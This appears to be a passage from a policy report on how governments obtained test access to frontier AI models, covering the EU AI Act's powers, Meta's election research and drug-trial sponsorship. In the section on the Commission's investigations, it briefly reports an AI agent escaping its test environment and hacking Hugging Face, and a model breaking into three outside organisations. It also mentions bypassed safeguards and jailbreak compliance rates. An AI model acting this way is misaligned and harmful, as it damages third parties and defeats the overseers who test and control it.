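The European Commission, the EU's executive, held four or five meetings with Anthropic after the April announcement, but the talks stalled, according to The Next Web. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in May that weeks of trying to get access to the model had failed. OpenAI was already sharing its GPT-5.5-Cyber model with the Commission's AI Office and with European businesses and governments.

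Anthropic may not have been free to agree. Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that the company believed it needed US clearance before giving foreign governments access, and a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked, on national security grounds, some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to expand the programme. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the delay was Anthropic's own choice.

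Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe reported that the two sides still had to agree on conditions for "secure access". On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 101 days after news of the offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, but the agency already had OpenAI's week-old GPT-6 Astra.

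Japan asked the US government instead. At a meeting on May 12, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, of plans to give Japan access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Officials from Japan's three largest banks also met Bessent that day. The Japanese government and some financial institutions got access on June 2, three weeks later.

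Katayama described the terms in *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (Financial Services Agency of Japan, 2026). The banks had private contracts with Anthropic, and the Japanese government paid nothing. She would not name the banks or say how many there were. She also said that having access was different from starting work, because the banks and their software suppliers still had to prepare for testing.

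Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic executives soon after the first release, The Logic reported. On June 2 he confirmed that Canada had joined Glasswing, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Canada gets access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. Canada has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024. The institute took part in the talks about Mythos, according to an answer recorded by the Senate of Canada, but Solomon did not name it as a recipient of access.

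| Government | Whom it asked | Access | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Anthropic, later also the White House | Offer around June 1; Mythos 5 by September 10 | ENISA only, under unpublished security conditions |
| Japan | The US Treasury | Mythos Preview on June 2 | Government and some financial institutions; no government payment |
| Canada | Anthropic | Mythos by June 2 | Through the national cybersecurity centre, to find and fix weaknesses |

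Anthropic's June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so other governments may have joined. Katayama also mentioned an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Her remark suggests that the US government had considered Australia and New Zealand before Japan, but she did not say what either country received.

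### What the June export order did to the newcomers

The US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after Japan and Canada announced their access. According to The Next Web (2026), it applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

The order did not mention Mythos Preview, and several companies told Bloomberg that they could still use it. Bloomberg also reported that ENISA had lost access, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. ENISA was still negotiating its conditions at the start of June, so it is unclear whether it lost actual access or only an offer of it.

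Foreign governments could not judge whether the order was justified. Heise reported that a tip from Amazon about getting past Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order, and that Amazon's report was not public. On June 16, four days after the order, Katayama said Japan had still not received a precise official explanation (Japan's Financial Services Agency, second *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She could not rule out that three days of worldwide release had increased the risk to Japan. She said Japan would be satisfied with treatment as good as any other country's if Washington was going to control what companies disclosed.

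The Commission also warned that US export controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory, and then held talks with the White House (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). European pressure may have helped, but ENISA waited another 11 weeks for access.

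### What the AI Act allows

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU has a legal right to test models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. (Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules applied.) The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, which can escalate in four steps:

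1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
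4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the information it has gathered is too thin to show whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it must give the developer its reasons and a deadline.

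Article 92 does not specify what kind of access is enough. "Other technical means" could cover a helpful-only version that already exists, but it is harder to read the phrase as requiring a company to build one.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further on this point. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Signatories promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models as part of the assessment before release. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards, where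 these exist.

A company that follows the code therefore provides much of what AISI had to negotiate for. But the company chooses the evaluators, who don't have to work for a government, so it could comply fully without showing the AI Office an unreleased model.

#### Models that nobody offers in Europe

The Act covers a developer anywhere in the world if it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. An American company that sells a model only to Americans, or keeps it for its own staff, is generally outside these rules. The Act also covers some finished foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but that clause doesn't extend to the models inside them.

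In April 2026 the AI Office probably had no right to examine Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had supplied it only to about 40 vetted American companies and a few government bodies. The case for such a right became stronger once European organisations could join Glasswing, since supplying a model to a few businesses may still count as placing it on the market. The Commission could also have based a claim on Fable 5, which Heise described as a variant of Mythos. If the two products share one underlying model, selling Fable 5 to Europeans places that model on the market, and the AI Office could claim a right to examine it. No court has ruled on this argument.

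A second dispute is over whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. Lawyers quoted in press reports about the AI Office's first investigations disagree, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which describes a planned trial.

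The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and the AI Act expects developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks throughout that life. Once a model is on sale, this supports asking the company how it handled the model before launch. It gives much weaker support for demanding access to a model that the company has not yet released and might never release in Europe. For pre-deployment testing, the EU still depends mostly on voluntary access.

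### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

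Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was investigating two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

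That improves on a voluntary arrangement. If AISI tells a company that its documents are inadequate, the company can decline to provide more, whereas the AI Office can ask again under a law that punishes false or incomplete answers.

In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

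By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no compulsory model evaluations, restrictions or fines. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell had urged EU leaders to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those claims.

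A small staff is one likely reason for the slow start. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the AI Office must be able to test models' hacking abilities in-house. It noted that ENISA had spent weeks asking a private American company for a place in Glasswing.

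### What gives a government leverage

Market size has not determined how soon a government gets access to a model. The EU, with about 450 million people, waited until September, while Canada, with about a tenth as many, had access by June 2. The EU's large market may explain why OpenAI was so willing to help Brussels, since cooperating helps a company win European customers. If so, competition between developers gives a government some leverage over the less cooperative company. But a large market doesn't help when the US government forbids a sale, as Europe found on June 12.

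Through its law, the EU has obtained answers to questions and perhaps somewhat faster access. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Regnier said in May that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos if it needed to. ENISA got Mythos 5 within six weeks of that date. It is uncertain whether the powers contributed, because Anthropic had made its offer two months before they began and the legal right to evaluate models belongs to the AI Office, not to ENISA. Regnier credited "constructive engagement".

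A fine is also a limited threat when the US government opposes access. A company with €30 billion in annual turnover would risk at most €900 million for defying the AI Office. If an American order forbade it to hand over the model, it would risk penalties at home and far more in lost sales, as Anthropic did in June. The company could also stop offering new models in Europe, so that the Act would not apply to them.

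Testing skill has worked best for Britain as a way to get access, because its institute, AISI, finds flaws that the companies want to know about. That skill is hard for latecomers such as the AI Office and the Canadian institute to acquire, because testers learn by working on frontier models, which already requires access. AISI's skill also did not protect it from the White House's request in September.

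Shared intelligence is harder to assess because its results may be secret. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes and Japan does not, yet both announced access to Mythos on the same day. Canada may have received something earlier without saying so. Membership did not exempt Canadians in June, when the order suspended access for all foreign nationals, as Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*.

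A government can also offer sites for data centres. In principle, local courts and inspectors can reach a model that runs on servers in Japan or France. No government is publicly known to have obtained test access this way. Hosting would not have helped in June, because the order depended on the user's nationality, not the servers' location.

Investment may have helped Japan get access to OpenAI's models. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son has put money into the company and is working with it on defensive AI in Japan. By June 2 Japan had access to GPT-5.5, and two weeks later Katayama planned to use a visit by OpenAI's chief technology officer to press Japan's case. Japan therefore had a channel to the company, but this doesn't show that the investment led to the access, since OpenAI also shared models with the EU.

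Japan's most effective leverage was its banks' connection to American ones. Katayama argued that finance cannot function without cross-border transactions, and that a particularly large volume of instant payments passes between Japan and the United States. A successful attack on a Japanese bank could therefore hurt Americans. This argument appealed to US interests and brought Japan access in three weeks.

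But it also depends on Washington continuing to agree, since Constantin reported that the White House had taken over approving the partner lists under a programme called Gold Eagle. Every other source of leverage puts pressure on the company, which can now say that the decision is not its own.

### Sharing results instead of models

Governments that cannot get access to a model could rely on other governments that have it. The obvious forum for this is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

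The network's early joint exercises dealt with methods. After the trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1, members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. All three models are open-weight, so nobody needed privileged access. The exercises showed that institutes in different countries can agree on a common test, but not that an institute can share what it learns from an unreleased commercial model.

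Members also pay for research together. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its AI Safety Institute would contribute $1 million to AISI's research on alignment. The money supports research that both countries can use, but it does not entitle Canada to AISI's test results.

Published results can replace direct access for some purposes. For general questions about what a model can do, one competent test may be enough for everyone. For example, a Canadian official who wants to know whether frontier models can break into a hardened company network can read AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra for free and learn nearly as much as by repeating the test.

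AISI's published research is less useful for questions that depend on the country. Katayama noted that Japanese banks still run many of their systems on their own premises, which could create particular weaknesses and ways to defend them. AISI did not build its simulated networks to study those conditions, and a reader of its reports cannot change the instructions and rerun the test. Readers also get the findings late, so a government that relied on AISI's published results for Mythos 5.1 could not have used them to prepare for the launch.

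A government that relies on another country's test also loses a second chance to find a flaw. Suppose three institutes each have a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw. If all three test the model independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If one tests and the other two read its report, the chance stays at 40%. Institutes that share methods tend to miss the same flaws, so the real benefit is smaller, but it disappears only if they test in exactly the same way.

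The institutes with the best access may also be unable to share their most valuable findings. A company that gives AISI an unreleased model expects confidentiality, and AISI has not published terms that would let it pass details to other governments, such as Japan's. CAISI has stopped publishing reports, and the NSA controls the classified assessments. Allied governments may receive more in private, but Katayama's experience in June suggests that they can't rely on this.

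As a compromise, other governments could write tests for AISI to run. Japan's institute, for example, could write an exercise that simulates a Japanese bank's network and ask AISI to run it on the next model. Japan would choose the test and see the results, and the developer would have to trust only one outside tester. AISI would need the developer's consent and would have to use some of its scarce testing time, and Japan would have to reveal what its banks' networks look like.

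Some governments also want to bargain together. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supports. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that a draft of Canada's national AI strategy included plans for a "multilateral alliance" to secure its own AI capacity. An alliance could combine Europe's law and market with Britain's testing skill and Japan's investors, which would make it harder for a company or Washington to refuse them access. But if its members all relied on AISI to examine American models, a single White House request like the one in September would cut them all off.

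## Company control of research on social media and medicines

AISI and CAISI have published too few results on closed models to show whether depending on developers changes what they find. Social media and medicine offer better evidence, because researchers in both fields have worked under terms set by companies for much longer. In 2020 Facebook let outside researchers run experiments on its product, much as OpenAI now does with AISI. In medicine, researchers have compared thousands of company-sponsored trials with trials funded by others.

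### The contract behind the 2020 election studies

In August 2020 Facebook (now Meta) announced a joint project with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. Under the main terms (Facebook, 2020), the academics would take no money from the company. Facebook could read each paper before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject a paper. Both sides would register their hypotheses and methods in advance so that readers could check whether any results were missing.

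Facebook could reject a proposed experiment only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. The lead academics made the final decisions about the analysis and the text. These terms gave them more freedom to publish than OpenAI gives its private testers in the contract excerpts it has released.

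Meta paid the research costs and handled all the information about individual users, Savchuk (2023) reports in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they could not load the raw data onto their own computers. The project later deposited de-identified data in a public archive, so other researchers can repeat much of the analysis.

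### What the experiments found

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of Facebook's ranking algorithm, which normally chooses the posts a user sees first. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, the researchers gave a random group of volunteers a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with volunteers who kept the ordinary feed.

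Volunteers with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook. Posts from untrustworthy sources, which made up about 2.6% of the average volunteer's feed, increased by 69%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. But the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

A second experiment had a similar result. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the share of content that 23,377 users saw from people and groups who shared their politics to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed noticeably, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

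Small effects over three months don't show that social media has had little effect on American politics. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook, points out that hostility between the parties' supporters has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, while the experiments measured effects of less than 0.03. He estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would detect, because they changed one person's feed for a short time and didn't change the feeds of that person's friends and family. Multiplied by 20, an effect of 0.03 would be 0.6, more than half of the increase. Cunningham doubts the true figure is that high, partly because polarisation was already growing 20 years before social media existed.

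The experiments also tested only the effect of taking people away from the algorithm, or away from like-minded posts, after years of exposure. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a later seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter) that switched some users to the algorithm and others away from it. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions, while those who switched the other way, as in the Facebook study, showed no comparable change. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched.

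The experiment on X involved a different platform and took place in different years, so it can't show what the Facebook researchers would have found if they had tested the other direction. Nyhan and colleagues decided against that test on ethical grounds, because they didn't want to risk making their volunteers more extreme.

### "Independence by permission"

When the first four papers came out in July 2023, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Facebook had invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and carried out 41 interviews. In *Science*, which published three of the four papers, he called the research rigorous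 and trustworthy, but said it had "independence by permission" and should not be a model for later projects.

Wagner explained the verdict in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), saying that Meta had not changed any results but had influenced the team's earlier decisions about what to study and in what order.

Some academics wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta refused, so the team could only remove or reorder things Facebook already had. The contract may have allowed this, since building a new feed takes engineers' time and Meta could reject designs as impractical. But the refusal meant the project could only test whether a few simple changes would help, rather than look for a better feed.

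The team also had to decide which of its 17 papers to write first. Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they privately thought were the least likely to find large effects. The resulting headlines in July 2023 suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner acknowledged an innocent explanation for the recommendation, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most attractive to a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order, although starting with a paper describing everything that circulated on Facebook would have made a different first impression.

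The academics also did not always know what they could ask for. One team wanted data on which users followed which, and understood that Meta could not provide it. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have supplied network data, and that another team on the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

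Malhotra, one of the lead academics, defended the arrangement to Savchuk. He argued that anyone who wants data from inside these companies can either work with them or wait for the law to change, and that waiting means doing no research. Wagner agreed that the academics could not have done the studies any other way, but he objected to treating the project as proof that voluntary cooperation is enough.

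### A feed that changed during the experiment

After the election on November 3, 2020, while the chronological-feed experiment was still running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the news feed, some of them designed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with an ordinary feed that these changes had altered, and had not reported the changes.

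Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during the emergency period. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Readers could have taken that earlier finding as evidence that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, although some of the protection was temporary.

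The emergency changes could have affected about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation suggests that without them the ordinary feed would have shown about 32% less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If they had the same effect on all 91 days, the difference would have been 22%. These figures are only a guide because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, but under both estimates the ordinary algorithm still showed people less of it than a chronological feed.

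Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Malhotra likewise told Savchuk that the findings applied only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. That caveat addresses part of the criticism, but it leaves out the change to the ordinary feed halfway through the study, which readers need to know about to interpret the 41%.

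The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the two groups' attitudes did not diverge even though the emergency changes made their feeds more different in this respect.

The same changes have the opposite effect on the project's newest paper. For half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, the researchers removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. They found no change in any of ten outcomes on either platform. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, notes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the control group's feed was already unusually clean, so the experiment measured only the benefit of cleaning it further. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

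Rizoiu also questions the paper's headline finding that untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. That figure leaves out any source that the fact-checkers missed. Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, though software then applied their verdicts to many similar posts. The academics had the final say over the text, but they had to use Meta's system to decide which sources counted as untrustworthy.

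Bagchi and colleagues raise a more general problem. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its product. A company that knows when outsiders are studying it could therefore improve its product just for the length of the study. Nobody has shown that Meta did this in 2020, and the disputed election was itself an obvious reason for the emergency changes.

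### When companies closed the research tools

Researchers could once do many studies of social media without partnering with the companies. Twitter gave them free access to large amounts of data until 2023, when it announced that it would charge. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. *Misinformed about misinformation*, an article in a Harvard journal, says this made it even harder to study how social media affects political beliefs.

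The closures also make it harder to check research that companies approved. Bagchi and colleagues could test the 2020 findings because Meta had released a dataset of the links people shared on Facebook. As of September 2024, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to run the same check on the November 2024 election.

A company can also end a line of research by changing its product. Meta stopped paying for fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the intervention it tested relied on the fact-checkers' verdicts and is therefore no longer possible there, and that people's exposure to falsehoods could increase considerably.

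Some researchers have experimented without a platform's help. In summer 2024 one team recruited X users who agreed to use the site through a web browser, where the team's software reordered their feeds as the pages loaded. For some of them, the software cut posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or democratic norms by 91%. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that after ten days this had changed how participants felt about the other party. The team could choose its own intervention, which Meta had not allowed in 2020. But the team could not reach people who used X only on their phones, and X could block such software.

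European law now gives researchers a right to some of this data. On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, as Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The fine also covered misleading account badges and a poor archive of advertisements. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X then had 90 working days to fix the access problem. Twitter had announced the end of free access almost three years before the fine.

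### Who pays for a drug trial

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

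Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent trials favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would find that it worked and 67% would reach a favourable conclusion. The reviewers considered the 1.27 figure moderately reliable and the 1.34 figure less so. They had too little data on harmful side effects to tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

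Poor methods don't explain the difference. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on the usual checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. Sponsors may instead choose weak competing drugs for the comparison, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. They may also be good at picking drugs that work, since no one wants to pay for a large trial of a drug that will probably fail. The review can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random.

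The reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored trials than in other trials. This is harder to explain by companies' good judgement in choosing drugs to test, because the authors wrote their conclusions after seeing the data.

More recent trials also tend to favour the companies that fund them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and in about 80% of those that also had other funding. Heavily cited trials are a poor sample of all trials, because doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work, but this applies to both groups.

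Outside academics often have little to do with the data even when their names are on the paper. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one of the trials.

### Missing trials and contracts that limit publication

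The best measurement of what companies leave out comes from antidepressant trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must send its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those it never publishes. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what appeared in journals. The trials tested 12 drugs on 12,564 patients.

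| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs also seemed about a third more effective in the journals than in the full data. They still worked better than a placebo on average, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit.

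Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of this the companies caused, because journals also prefer positive results. But that preference can't fully explain why 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive were reported as positive in published articles.

Companies can influence publication through contracts. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty protocols limited what the researchers could publish. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles from these trials mentioned the limits.

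That sample is small, old and from one city, but Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, still described such agreements as common a decade later. The study shows what companies were entitled to do, not how often they did it. Omitting these terms from the published articles was the clearer failing, because readers couldn't judge for themselves. METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto its review, so its readers learned more than readers of any of these Danish trials did.

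### What trial registration changed

If researchers have to announce a trial before it begins, outsiders can notice if the results never appear. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals said they would publish only trials that had been publicly registered before the first patient enrolled, starting with trials that began in July 2005. Companies wanted their trials in these journals, so the editors could enforce the rule without a law. A 2007 US law then required companies and universities to register most trials of approved drugs and post the results.

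Trials did find fewer benefits once they were registered in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments that a US government institute had funded. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, all of which had registered. Registration probably explains part of the fall, because researchers can less easily pick out a flattering result after seeing the data. Heart patients' ordinary care also improved over those decades, which left less room for a new treatment to help.

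In 2022, Turner and other colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had published seven of the 15 negative trials as negative, up from three of 36 in the earlier comparison. Six remained unpublished, and two were published as positive.

Many trial sponsors did not follow the law. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all. Regulators had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities did, perhaps because they have staff to deal with regulators.

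Registration also does not change who holds the data. The full protocol was available for 359 of the 409 recent company-funded trials, but the data were directly available to others for only five.

### What carries over to AI testing

Cochrane's figures on sponsorship don't apply to AISI or CAISI, because developers don't pay them. The figures are more relevant to the tests that developers run on their own models and report in system cards. The developer chooses these tests, runs them, and writes the conclusions, as a drug company does in many trials. A similar mismatch between results and conclusions probably appears in the short summaries that companies publish alongside the full cards.

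AISI's position is closer to that of the academics who worked with Meta. Those academics took no money and could publish what they found, but they needed the company's product and had to ask for everything they wanted to see. If the comparison holds, outsiders should look for company influence mainly in which models AISI receives, which questions it can study and what it does not know to ask for, and less in altered results.

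AISI is better off than those academics were in two respects. It runs its own tests and keeps the records, so it does not have to watch a company's employee analyse the data on a shared screen. It can also design an entirely new test, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, whereas Meta would not let the academics invent a new feed. But the academics had less reason than AISI to worry about future access, because they had a single project with a fixed end.

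AI models, like news feeds, are also easier to change than drugs. A tablet in a pharmacy contains the same substance as the one in the trial, and a laboratory can check this, whereas a developer can alter a model or its filters overnight, during or after a test. Government testers could ask for a dated list of such changes to attach to their results. A similar list from Facebook would have prevented most of the dispute about its emergency measures.

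The antidepressant study would be hard to repeat with AI models. It was possible because the FDA held the unpublished trials and outsiders could read its reviews. CAISI's evaluations are the nearest equivalent, but most are unpublished, and unlike drug companies, which can't choose which of their trials the FDA sees, AI developers choose which models to submit.

A public register of tests would need less cooperation. Medical journals could require registration because companies wanted to appear in them, but AISI publishes on its own website and could register its tests on its own. AISI could list each test under its existing code name on the day it starts, with an expected reporting date, and add the model's name after the launch.

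## Research that needs no company's permission

CAISI and AISI can study an open-weight model without asking its developer, because anyone can download it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. CAISI's best-known reports on closed American models are still those on the two joint tests from 2024.

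### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

| Model | Report | Ability | Safeguards and political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
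| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Never refused in ten tasks that involved writing attack code |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | 32% on a hacking test, against 24% for GLM-5.2 | Did not refuse to attempt attacks |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Staff downloaded the weights from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so the company could not log their prompts or change the model during testing. They repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to make sure they had set the model up correctly.

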